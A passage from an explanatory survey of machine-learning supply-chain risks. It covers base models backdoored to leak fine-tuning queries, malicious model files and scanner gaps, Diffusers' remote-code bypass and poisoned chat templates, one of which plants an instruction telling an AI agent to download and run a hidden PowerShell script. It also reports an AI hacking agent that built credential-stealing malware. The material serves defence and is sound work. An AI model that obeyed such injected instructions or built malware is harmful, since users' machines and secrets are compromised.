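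The experiments used four base models with 3 to 32 billion weights and two private datasets of 5,000 queries each. Fewer than 0.3% of the private queries appeared in the publisher's own data. The publisher recovered up to 76.3% of the private queries word for word when it had to guess their opening words, and 94.9% from the largest model when it knew the opening words and how many queries began with each.

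In one model with 7 billion weights, tampering increased the leakage at least fourfold. Zhang and colleagues recovered 39.6% of the queries from the altered version and between 5.0% and 9.1% from the unaltered one, depending on the test.

Reaching 76.3% required the publisher to request 2,000 replies for each opening word it kept, so 50 words would require 100,000 replies. Many of those replies contain invented queries, and the publisher has no sure way to tell them from real ones. Guessing the opening words was also easier than it might be in practice, because the list of common opening words came partly from the same public collection as one of the "private" datasets.

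Fine-tuning for longer increased recovery here, although it erased some of the backdoors described earlier. Recovery rose with each pass through the private data until about the seventh or eighth, then levelled off. Each pass makes the private queries more probable, as in the step from 0.5 to 0.9 above, but leaves the secret instruction, like other rare triggers, largely intact. Training only an adapter or rounding the finished model to 8 bits also gave almost no protection.

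### Why queries can be worth more than answers

Anyone can get answers by asking the chatbot questions, but the queries that the firm trained it on are harder to get. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for 5x + 3 when 5x − 3 = 12. Anyone who has the problem can work out that the answer is 18, but nobody can reconstruct the problem from that answer. Customers' queries may also contain names, addresses and details of a broken lock. If specialists wrote the answers, however, those may be the expensive part of the data.

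Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, measured what an attacker could do with stolen queries. They gave extracted mathematics problems to a fine-tuned model, then trained a copy from the same base model on the problems and answers. This raised the score for similarity to the reference answers from 24.0 to 31.0, closing about four-fifths of the gap to the original's 32.5. But they had selected the extracted problems that most resembled the real fine-tuning problems, which an attacker could not do without having the real ones. Problems extracted from an untampered model raised the score almost as much, to 30.3. Tampering therefore adds little to an attacker's ability to copy a product's skills, and matters more when the queries themselves are confidential.

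### A second team recovered much less

Furukawa and Oprea also reran the attack by Zhang and colleagues. Across four models and three datasets, they recovered between 0.2% and 5.7% of the queries, even though they counted near-copies as well as exact ones. On the finance data, which both teams used, two of the four altered base models leaked less than their unaltered versions, about 1% of queries instead of 2%.

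Query length explains part of the difference. The finance queries average 12 tokens, while those in the other two datasets average 64 and 170. If the model has a 0.9 probability of producing each token correctly, its chance of producing a whole query is 28% at 12 tokens, 0.1% at 64 and about one in 60 million at 170.

Length can't explain the low result on the finance data. More likely causes are that Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned for three passes instead of five and requested far fewer replies, though neither team has shown how much each difference matters. In Furukawa and Oprea's own attack, requesting ten times as many replies raised recovery from 6.5% to 19.3%. The 76.3% is therefore what a persistent publisher can recover from short queries under favourable settings, and a typical firm might lose much less.

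### Earlier attacks needed more access

A privacy backdoor is an alteration to a base model that makes later fine-tuning leak more of its training data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered a model's weights so that fine-tuning would write individual training examples into them. The attack relies on a unit in the network that responds only to rare inputs. When an example x activates the unit, training changes the unit's weights by c × x, where c is a number, and changes its bias, a constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs, by c. If x is (0.2, 0.8) and c is −0.5, the weights change by −0.10 and −0.40, and the bias changes by −0.5. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change recovers (0.2, 0.8). The update also switches the unit off, so later training does not overwrite the stored example.

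This method recovered dozens of examples from image and text classifiers, but the attacker had to read the fine-tuned model's weights. With black-box access, Feng and Tramèr could tell with certainty whether the training data included a chosen example, but they could extract whole examples only from simple models.

Another *Privacy Backdoors* paper (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) tampered with base models to improve membership inference. Before releasing a language model, the attacker made it memorise a list of candidate records. Fine-tuning reinforced the records that were also in the victim's data, while the model partly forgot the others. When 1% of the absent records were wrongly flagged, the attack detected 87.4% of those present, compared with 4.9% for an unaltered base model. The model had only 125 million weights, and each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which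 made memorisation easier. *PreCurious* (2024) also altered a base model to increase memorisation, and found that training only a small set of weights no longer kept the data private.

None of these methods suits short random secrets, such as the access keys that programs use as passwords. A random key is hard for a model to memorise from one appearance, and its opening characters are hard for an attacker to guess. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, tried the approach of Zhang and colleagues on such secrets and recovered none. Their own attack recovered more than 98%, but it required the victim to run malicious code supplied with the model.

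| Attack | What the publisher needs after release | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and Tramèr | The finished model's weights, in most cases | Whole training examples |
| Wen and colleagues | Candidate records and the model's confidence scores | Whether the fine-tuning data included each record |
| Zhang and colleagues | Text replies in large numbers | Many of the queries |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | Text replies from a model trained with the publisher's code | Exact secrets, such as access keys |

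All of these are laboratory results, in which the researchers played both publisher and victim.

### Where a firm can break the chain

The publisher succeeds only if the firm picks the altered base model, fine-tunes it in a way that makes it memorise sensitive data, and lets the publisher query the fine-tuned model.

The firm can avoid many altered bases by downloading from a developer it trusts. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. A checksum can reveal an altered copy of a well-known model, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest developer. Testing for the secret instruction is also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found that a differently worded request for training queries recovered 26.7% of them from one altered model, which might alert a careful firm. When the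 secret instruction was a meaningless phrase instead, an ordinary request recovered only 6.2%, little more than from an unaltered model.

A firm that collects its fine-tuning data from the public is at risk of leaking it even if nobody has tampered with the base model. Furukawa and Oprea showed that an outsider who contributed 100 of about 5,000 training examples could raise the recovery rate for other people's queries from 2.4% to 8.4% on one model. The best filter they tried caught 39% of the planted examples, and most of the examples it flagged were harmless.

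Restricting access works well for an internal tool, since the publisher can learn nothing from a model it cannot query. But anyone can sign up for a public chatbot, including the publisher. If the firm allowed 100 replies per account per day, collecting 100,000 would take one account almost three years but 50 accounts only 20 days. A limit means the attacker needs more time or more accounts, and it raises the chance of noticing the attack, but it also somewhat inconveniences heavy users. Hiding probabilities does nothing against an attack that reads only text. Even against Wen and colleagues' attack, showing only the five highest probabilities left a detection rate of 44.8%.

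Output filters are less dependable. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested a general safety filter against their own attack, and it missed 23% of the secrets leaked in plain text and 94% of those leaked in disguised form. A filter that compares each reply with the private data should be better at catching exact copies, but the firm would have to keep the data accessible to the live system. Such a filter could also help attackers with membership inference, because a blocked reply suggests that the text was in the training data.

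The easiest defence for most firms is to stop the model from memorising the queries. A chatbot only has to write answers, so the firm can set its training software to learn from the answers alone. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the average overlap between the replies and real queries fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, and they judged extraction infeasible. The firm has to check the setting, because the version of Hugging Face's TRL training library that they used learned from queries by default. Furukawa and Oprea found that the change reduced near-copies but didn't eliminate leakage from poisoned data. The change also doesn't protect secrets in the answers, so the firm should remove names and passwords from the data before training. This takes work and seldom removes everything. Li, Zhou and colleagues cite Canadian regulators who found sensitive information in the conversations used to fine-tune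 two of OpenAI's models, despite filtering and human review.

Differential privacy mathematically limits what a model can reveal about any one training example. Training caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise. Including or leaving out one example can then change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small permitted exception. The firm chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. The factor is about 55 at ε = 4 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

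In a test by Zhang and colleagues on mathematics problems, differential privacy at ε = 4 cut the average overlap from 50.9% to 0.9%. But the model's accuracy fell from 14.0% to 1.2%, and training took about 1.5 times as much time and memory. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that the same setting stopped their attack but removed more than half the benefit of fine-tuning. Malicious model code could also switch the protection off.

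In Zhang and colleagues' test, loosening the setting to ε = 100 still kept the overlap to 1.3%, with accuracy at 4.6%. The loose setting stopped this particular attack, but it may not stop others. Feng and Tramèr built altered models that leaked nearly as much as is mathematically possible, and concluded that ε values above 8, which some real systems have used, are unsafe when the base model's publisher is untrusted.

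Defences that do less harm to the model may be possible. *Tokens for Learning, Tokens for Unlearning* (2025) tested defences on an altered version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, membership inference scored 0.911 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.533 with differential privacy and 0.499 with the paper's own training method, which also did less harm to the model's command of language. The test did not cover extraction, so it does not show whether the method would stop a publisher from recovering whole queries.

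## Model files that can run code when loaded

Li, Zhou and colleagues could steal access keys because the victim ran code supplied with the model. Many people treat a model file as passive data, like a photograph, but loading or running it can make the computer carry out instructions the publisher chose.

Code in a model file runs with the permissions of whoever loads it, so on an engineer's computer it could copy the staff photographs or steal saved passwords before anyone has tested whether the office lock recognises faces. A backdoor in the weights can make the lock name the wrong person, but it can't read the firm's email.

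The two problems also need different defences. Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, but it can't undo what the file's code did when the engineer opened it. Loading the file on an isolated computer limits what its code can reach, but it doesn't remove a backdoor from the weights, so the backdoor is still there when the model is installed in the lock.

### Pickle, a format made of instructions

Python, the language most machine learning developers use, has a built-in module called pickle for saving objects, such as models, to disk. A pickle file contains a list of steps for rebuilding an object, such as "make a list, put 0.503 in it, then add 0.507". A step can also name a function for Python to call, which helps with complicated objects. An attacker can name a function that runs commands on the computer, and Python will call it while loading the file, even if the user never runs the model.

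PyTorch's traditional model format is a compressed pickle file. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two such files that the security firm ReversingLabs found. Their code opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Screenshots suggest that the files had been on Hugging Face for more than eight months, though ReversingLabs thought they looked more like tests of a new method than a serious campaign. Another security firm, Rapid7, found attackers using pickle-based models on Hugging Face to deliver remote access trojans, which give an attacker control of the infected computer.

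PyTorch has a safer setting, weights_only, which accepts tables of numbers and simple values and refuses to fetch other functions. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that this solves only part of the problem, because the user must then get the code that defines the model from somewhere else.

### Code that describes the model

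A model needs code as well as weights, because the weights don't specify what each layer does or how data passes between layers. The user's software already contains this code for common designs, but the publisher of a new design often supplies it as a custom model class, written in Python, which users have to run to use the model. PyTorch Hub, a tool for loading models from GitHub, downloads a repository and runs its loading code with no automatic security check. Publishers can also include a separate loading script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that included one while impersonating an OpenAI release.

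A computation graph describes the model as a list of operations, such as "multiply", "add" and "pick the largest", instead of as Python code. Its safety depends on which operations the list may contain. TensorFlow, Google's deep learning framework, includes operations that can read files and send messages over a network. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues published TensorAbuse, an attack that puts these legitimate operations into a model's graph. The operations run when someone uses the model, so a user who watched only the loading step would see nothing wrong. TensorFlow's developers describe its SavedModel format as insecure for untrusted models.

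ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, permits only a limited set of operations, so a file is unlikely to be able to run arbitrary code. This restriction also makes the format less flexible. Many models made with scikit-learn, a popular library for simpler kinds of machine learning, can't be converted to ONNX, and the format is better suited to running a model than to training it further.

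### When a configuration file names code to run

Some frameworks replace pickle with JSON, a plain text format for names, numbers and lists. A JSON file can't run a program by itself, but it can include a program's name. The format gives little protection if the software that reads the file looks up that name and runs whatever it finds.

Digregorio and colleagues compared how five frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs handle shared models. Two mechanisms, Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, were explicitly presented as secure and could restore a complete model from one file. The team read the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws, three in each. Every flaw let a crafted model run arbitrary code during loading or related use, and the severity scores ranged from 7.3 to 8.7 out of 10.

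A Keras configuration file names each layer of the model. In the first flaw, Keras looked up each name and checked little beyond whether it led to a function, so an attacker could name a function that starts another program. The developers then restricted the names to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The second flaw let an attacker get around this restriction by naming a Keras function that turns safe mode off. In the third flaw, Keras accepted the safe mode setting for an older file format but ignored it without a warning.

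Skops requires the user to approve any unfamiliar components before it loads them. Two of the flaws arose because Skops checked one part of a component's description but used another to decide what to run. For example, the user might approve a component labelled as a whole number while a different field in the file selected a dangerous function. The third flaw was in a tool that writes model descriptions. If a file wasn't in the expected format, the tool silently switched to a loader based on pickle.

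The developers have fixed all six, but Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on safe mode as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code," it wrote. Fixes also take a long time to reach users. After Keras released the version that fixed the first flaw, versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer ones.

Users trusted these settings more than they should have. The team showed short loading scripts to 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models and asked how comfortable they would be running the scripts, on a scale from 1 to 10. Turning on safe mode raised the average from 4.5 to 7.8 and cut the number worried about arbitrary code from 44 to 8, and half of those 8 worked in cybersecurity. PyTorch's weights_only setting accepts far less than safe mode does, but it raised the average less, from 5.9 to 7.0. Safe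 mode does lower the risk, but there are three ways around it, so the respondents were wrong to stop worrying. The team recruited them through social media and personal contacts, so the figures may not hold for developers in general.

### What file scanners miss

Of the five hubs, only Hugging Face documented that it scans models, and 39 of the 53 respondents said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested its scanning by uploading their six attacks, undisguised, several weeks after the flaws became public. They also uploaded comparison files, including harmless ones with and without custom code. Four scanners examined each file, and the site showed the most severe verdict.

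| Uploaded file | Could run hostile code | Label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, with a dangerous function named as a layer | Yes | Unsafe |
| Keras, turning safe mode off | Yes | None, because one scanner never finished |
| Keras, in the older format | Yes | Unsafe |
| Skops, first flaw | Yes | Safe |
| Skops, second flaw | Yes | Safe |
| Pickle file with a Skops file name | Yes | Unsafe |
| Keras, with harmless custom code | No | Unsafe |
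| Keras, without custom code | No | Safe |

None of the scanners supported Skops, so the "Safe" label on the two Skops files meant only that no scanner had found anything. The false alarms are also a problem, because a developer who often sees "Unsafe" on harmless models may start to ignore the warning. The test used too few files to measure how often scanners fail, but it shows that a malicious file can be labeled "Safe" even when nothing has been done to disguise it.

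Picklescan, a scanner for pickle files, relied on the file extension. It flagged a malicious pickle with a .pkl or .pt extension, but classified the same file as "not a pickle" when the extension was .skops or .json. Another scanner caught the file in that case.

A scanner can also miss hostile code by stopping at an error. Python carries out the steps in a pickle file in order, so a hostile command can run before a garbled step makes loading fail. The two models that ReversingLabs found were broken in this way. Picklescan reported an error at the garbled step and missed the dangerous function before it. According to Help Net Security, the publisher had also packed the models in an unusual archive format, which PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open either. Hugging Face removed the models and improved Picklescan's handling of broken files.

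*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a more dangerous mismatch. Someone put a malicious pickle inside a TAR archive, an old container format that PyTorch could open but none of the site's scanners could. The malicious code was in plain text. The file was disguised as a 24-layer language model but was only 10.2 kilobytes, about 30,000 times too small, so a simple size check would have exposed it.

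In each case the scanner read the file differently from the program that loaded it, a mismatch similar to the one Xiao and colleagues found with training images. A scanner could avoid some of these gaps by loading the model in an isolated environment and monitoring its behavior, and Digregorio and colleagues suggest moving toward this approach. But it could miss hostile code that waits for a particular date or computer before acting.

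### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors is a model format that stores tables of numbers with their names and sizes, and it cannot encode function calls. A firm that downloads a model in this format and already has trusted code for the model's architecture avoids pickle's risk of running malicious code during loading. The model's weights can still contain any of the backdoors described earlier.

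NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains that a typical safetensors repository includes separate configuration files alongside the weights. It may also include Python code if the model has an unusual design.

Even a format without code needs a program to read it, and that program can have bugs. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes one in llama.cpp, the program that runs GGUF files, with a severity score of 8.9. The bug was an integer overflow, in which a calculation gives a number too large for the space set aside for it. For example, if a file declares 60 items of 2 bytes each, the total is 120, but a counter with only two digits would show 20. The program would reserve 20 bytes and might then write 120, overwriting other parts of its memory. An attacker who controls what gets overwritten can sometimes take over the program. The developers have fixed this bug. Such bugs are easier to fix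 than a format that runs code by design, because fixing them doesn't remove anything honest users need.

### Approval at one request, code at another

Hugging Face's libraries have a trust_remote_code setting for models that include their own Python code. When it is off, as it is by default, the software should refuse to run code from the model's repository. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) reported that a crafted repository could bypass this protection in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and audio. The attack worked even when the user had explicitly turned the setting off.

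Diffusers made two requests to the hub to load a model. It first fetched a configuration file and checked whether the repository called for running its own code. It then fetched the remaining files and loaded any code required by the pipeline (the code that connects a model's parts). Approval depended on the first check, but nothing ensured that Diffusers would load only what it had checked. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) traces the problem to placing the check in the download step instead of the step that loads code, so anything that bypassed the download also bypassed the check.

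| Catalogue number | How code got past the check | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44513 | The code came from a second repository or from a copy already on the user's disk | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | The library turned an empty setting into a file name, and the check did not look for a file with that name | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | The publisher changed the configuration between the two requests | 7.5 |

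The last attack works only if the publisher switches the model's configuration from harmless to hostile between the requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports that this gap was about 0.3 seconds, and that the attack worked only if the user had no earlier copy of the model. The publisher would need good luck to catch one particular person. But if someone new downloads a popular model every ten seconds, each switch has about a 3% chance of catching a download in the gap. Anyone who starts a download after the switch is safe, because the check then detects the hostile version and stops it. The publisher has to switch back quickly to avoid notice and to try again.

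Hugging Face fixed all the reported variants in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the point where the library loads code. According to The Hacker News, the maintainers advised users who couldn't update at once to use only sources they had audited and to check local copies for unexpected Python files before loading them. The public record at GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, listed only proof-of-concept exploitation for the race condition. Zafran, where Zaban and Shani work, also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, and says Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged it.

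A hub itself can also be attacked through data that is run as code. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets. The attack did not require anyone to load a model, so the fix to Diffusers would not have stopped it.

### Instructions hidden in a chat template

A chat template is a small program that formats a conversation for a language model. When a user types a question, the template adds markers that show where each turn begins, and often a standing instruction such as "be concise". The model reads the combined text, but the chat window usually shows only what the user typed. A GGUF file normally contains both the template and the weights, while templates for safetensors and PyTorch models are stored in a separate file.

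Templates can do harm in two ways. JFrog, one of the firms whose scanners Hugging Face uses, describes a template that runs a command on the computer if the software processes it without restrictions. Programs such as llama.cpp prevent this with a restricted engine. But even a restricted template can add text, since that is its purpose, so an attacker can use it to give the model instructions that the user never sees. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described this method in 2025, and Fogel and colleagues tested it in 2026 on 18 models and four programs for running them.

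A malicious template can be written to add text only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase, so to a user it may look just like a backdoor in the weights. It is much easier to remove, because the firm can read the template, which is ordinary text, and replace it without retraining the model. The added text can lead to a computer being taken over only if the user acts on the model's reply or the model has tools that let it act.

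### Five malicious repositories on Hugging Face

In November 2026, a scan of Hugging Face found attackers using templates for this purpose. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a post from the security project Malspark, describes the scan, which covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, counts 226,310 GGUF repositories among them. The scan found five malicious GGUF repositories, from two accounts. It concentrated on poisoned templates and data hidden in GGUF files, so it may have missed other malicious models on the site.

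The first account, Mir2k, published two models advertised as uncensored. Each file had a Windows trojan appended after the weights. The models still ran normally because a GGUF file begins with a table that gives the position of everything the program loading it needs, and the program ignores anything after the last weights. The safetensors loader prevents this by rejecting any file that contains data beyond the declared weights.

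Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with ordinary templates. On 26 November, the account replaced those templates with ones that instructed the model to start every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If a user ran that line in PowerShell, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Models downloaded before 26 November contained the trojan but not the instruction to show users that line.

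According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a report from a German technology site, the trojan could steal saved passwords from three browsers, look for two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet, record keystrokes and spy through the webcam. It could also mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

The second account, timdedid, attached no program to its three models. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling an AI agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark couldn't recover the script, so only the attackers know what it would have done.

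By 27 November, the five repositories had 2,428 downloads (1,946 of the Mir2k models and 482 of the others), according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Malspark described these downloads as victims in the post's headline, but Düzgün notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. One person can download a file several times, and loading the models infected nobody. The true number of infections is unknown, but if one in a hundred downloads of the Mir2k models had led someone to run the command, there would have been about 19.

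Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. The count had reached 2,807 by then, according to 黃's article *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* on the Hong Kong news site HK01. KIberblick found a copy of one timdedid model still available that day on Ollama's hub, with 173 downloads, and confirmed that it matched the malicious file exactly. Removing a repository also doesn't delete copies that people have already saved.

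Antivirus programs and pickle scanners had not flagged the files. One reason may be their size, since Hugging Face scans only files under 2 gigabytes for malware, according to its documentation. One of the Mir2k models had 9 billion weights, which take up 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. To hide the trojan, Mir2k also put about half a megabyte of filler after it in one file, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other file, Mir2k compressed the trojan, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for.

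### Limiting what a bad file can reach

A firm can reduce the risk without knowing whether a particular file is malicious. It can choose a format that holds only weights, use its own trusted code for the model's design, and keep its loading software up to date. If it must run the publisher's code, it can use an isolated computer that holds no passwords and has little or no network access. The code may still run, but it has less to steal and no easy way to send it out. The firm should also use that computer to convert old pickle files to safetensors, since the conversion starts by loading the pickle.

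For language models, ThreatRoundup recommends supplying a reviewed template instead of using the one in the file. This would have prevented the hidden instructions in all five models, but it would not have removed the trojan in the Mir2k files. Malspark's tool, gguf-radar, checks for suspicious templates and extra data, and can rebuild the file without them while leaving the weights unchanged. KIberblick had not tested the tool, which was two days old at the time, and advised readers to inspect its code before running it.

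Firms should also record the checksum of the version they have reviewed and use only that version. An instruction was added to a Mir2k template on 26 November, so a firm that had reviewed the template the day before and kept that version would not have received it. If the firm had automatically downloaded the latest version, it would have received the instruction under the same model name and from the same account, after its review had found nothing wrong.

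## Names, popularity and missing proof of origin

The lock firm can use a checksum to find out whether a file has changed since its review, but not who made the file. The firm chose its base model by looking at a web page.

On Hugging Face, a model's address combines the publisher's account and the model's name, such as university-lab/face-model. Its page shows a description, called a model card, and counts of downloads and likes, and the site ranks trending models. An attacker can copy or inflate all of these signals, although they are informative when publishers are honest. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a study that graded model cards from 0 to 5 and found better cards on the 1,000 most-downloaded models than on the 1,000 least-downloaded.

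| What the user sees | How an attacker can get it |
|---|---|
| Model name | Use the same name under another account |
| Publisher's name | Register a similar name, claim an abandoned one or steal a login |
| Model card | Copy the genuine one |
| Downloads and likes | Generate them with scripts and fake accounts |
| Trending rank | Inflate the activity behind it |

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing stops a publisher from lying on a model card. Honest cards also leave out a lot of information. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models, only 14% of which disclosed their training datasets.

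### Authenticity, integrity and safety

A model is authentic if the publisher named on it really made it. It has integrity if nobody has changed it since that publisher released it. It is safe if it does no harm in its owner's intended use. None of these properties guarantees the others. If a stranger uploads an exact copy of the university laboratory's face model and claims to have trained it, the copy isn't authentic, but it is as safe as the original.

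A package published under its genuine name can also have altered contents. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes an attack on Ultralytics, a widely used AI software package. Attackers exploited a flaw to publish versions under the project's real name, and these versions secretly mined cryptocurrency. Developers noticed a discrepancy in the published package and warned others in public discussions, where the main thread drew more than 150 interactions.

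### The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that removes personal information from text, at openai/privacy-filter. On 7 May, HiddenLayer identified malicious code at a different address, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The imitator had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main change was an instruction to run a start-up file, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

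The page showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, an average of nearly four downloads a second. HiddenLayer judged both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its best evidence is that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the page had names in one of two machine-like patterns, mostly a first name, a surname and three digits. The account names don't show who downloaded the files, but someone who faked the likes would have had the same reason to fake the downloads.

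HiddenLayer did not report how many victims there were. The 244,000 figure doesn't measure this, because a user also had to run one of the files on a Windows computer to become a victim. Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer also found that another account had six repositories, with names such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose code fetched commands from the same web address. Some of the suspicious accounts that liked the imitation also followed this second account.

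Attackers can fake popularity on a large scale. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that JFrog found in late November 2026. The attackers' accounts gave each other's GitHub projects about 340,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or roughly 200 per project. The attackers were promoting fake game cheats, but the same method would work for models.

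### A fake Llama model with no known victims

An attacker can also use a familiar name without faking popularity. On 24 November 2026, a new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", named after one of Meta's models. The files contained code that steals passwords and keys, and no working model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation.

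Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine it was created on, apparently as a test, and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. From those secrets, JFrog concluded that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The person directing the agent remains unidentified.

Five hours later the same account, now under a different name, published a second model that contained no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about it, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no outside victim whose data had reached the attacker, so the campaign is evidence only of an attempt. It also shows that a publisher's name is weak identification. The account kept its internal number when it changed its name, but a user reading the model's page would have seen what looked like a new publisher.

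### Old names with new owners

When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, the name becomes available again, so a name that was trustworthy last year may now belong to someone else. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes what an attacker can do with such a name.

Suppose the university laboratory deletes its account. The lock firm's software still requests university-lab/face-model and gets an error. If an attacker then registers the old name and uploads another model at the same address, the software starts working again, but with the attacker's model.

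The firm has even less warning if the laboratory first transfers its model to a new account. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the firm's software keeps working. If the laboratory later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and the firm never sees an error.

Saraf and Balassiano found that the cloud services Google Vertex AI and Microsoft Azure AI Foundry still offered models whose publishers had been deleted. They registered abandoned publisher names, uploaded models containing their own code, and gained access to the environments that ran them. On Vertex AI, that environment was an isolated container with limited reach. Vertex AI also displayed a green check mark beside models that Google had verified could run on the service, and customers could easily mistake this mark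 for verification of the publisher. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that were exposed because they referred to addresses anyone could claim. This figure doesn't measure how many were attacked.

More recently, *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found similar confusion in the apps that Hugging Face hosts. It reports that the site built each app's web address by joining the account name and the app name with a hyphen. An app called "name" from the account "user-app" therefore got the same address as an app called "app-name" from the account "user". An attacker could use such a collision to put malicious code into other websites that displayed the app. The site also failed to cancel access tokens when an app changed owners, so someone who had created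 a token beforehand could still get in.

The firm can protect itself against reused names as well as malicious updates by requesting only the version it has reviewed, because that version won't exist in a repository that an attacker has recreated with a different model. Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that the firm keep a reviewed copy on its own storage and search its software for model names in easily overlooked places, such as default settings and comments.

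### Copies without a family record

Users often download a repackaged copy of a model instead of the original, and they depend on whoever repackaged it to record where it came from. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) counted 741,419 links between models on Hugging Face, each of which exists only because one model's page names another as its source. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports more than two million models on the site and cites research that found dependencies between language models "often implicit and poorly tracked". Some models without a link were trained from scratch, but a user can't tell which ones.

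A declared origin may also be false. According to ThreatRoundup, one of the models that carried a hidden trojan in November 2026 was called Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. The name describes a well-known base model that was modified to remove its refusals and converted to GGUF, but it isn't proof of any of these details.

Converting a model by rounding its weights changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches, even when everyone is honest. The converter could sign the new file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest converter can put an equally valid signature on a tampered copy. The signature identifies the converter but doesn't show that the copy came from the original.

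To check that, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the two files bit for bit. The files can differ even when nobody has tampered with them, because computers can round differently. Suppose two computers keep two significant digits and calculate 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. One that rounds after the multiplication gets 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.10. One that rounds only at the end gets 1.69 − 1.6 = 0.09. Such differences can change the stored weights, so the record has to include how the conversion program was built as well as which model was converted.

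Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, two of which contained no GGUF weights. None of the other 198 recorded enough information to repeat the conversion with certainty, partly because GGUF has no field for the build settings. Publishers also left out details they could have included, and only 19 model cards stated which release of the conversion program had been used.

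The gap looks fixable. In a trial on four of the repositories, the information on the cards was not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most popular 4-bit format. After Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a build setting that made the tested computers produce the same output, with almost no loss of quality. They propose that converters sign a record of the source weights, the rounding recipe, any calibration data, the build settings, and other parts such as the chat template.

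Such a record would expose a converter who tampers with the copy, but not the quantization attack described earlier. In that attack, the publisher doctors the original so that an honest conversion produces a harmful copy, and repeating the conversion would produce the same harmful copy.

### How model signing works

Meiklejohn and colleagues built a model-signing tool on top of Sigstore, an existing system for signing open-source software. The tool first calculates a hash, a checksum that is practically impossible to forge, from all the files in the model's folder.

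The publisher then logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that ties a one-time signing key to that identity, so the publisher has no long-term key to guard. The publisher signs the hash, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected.

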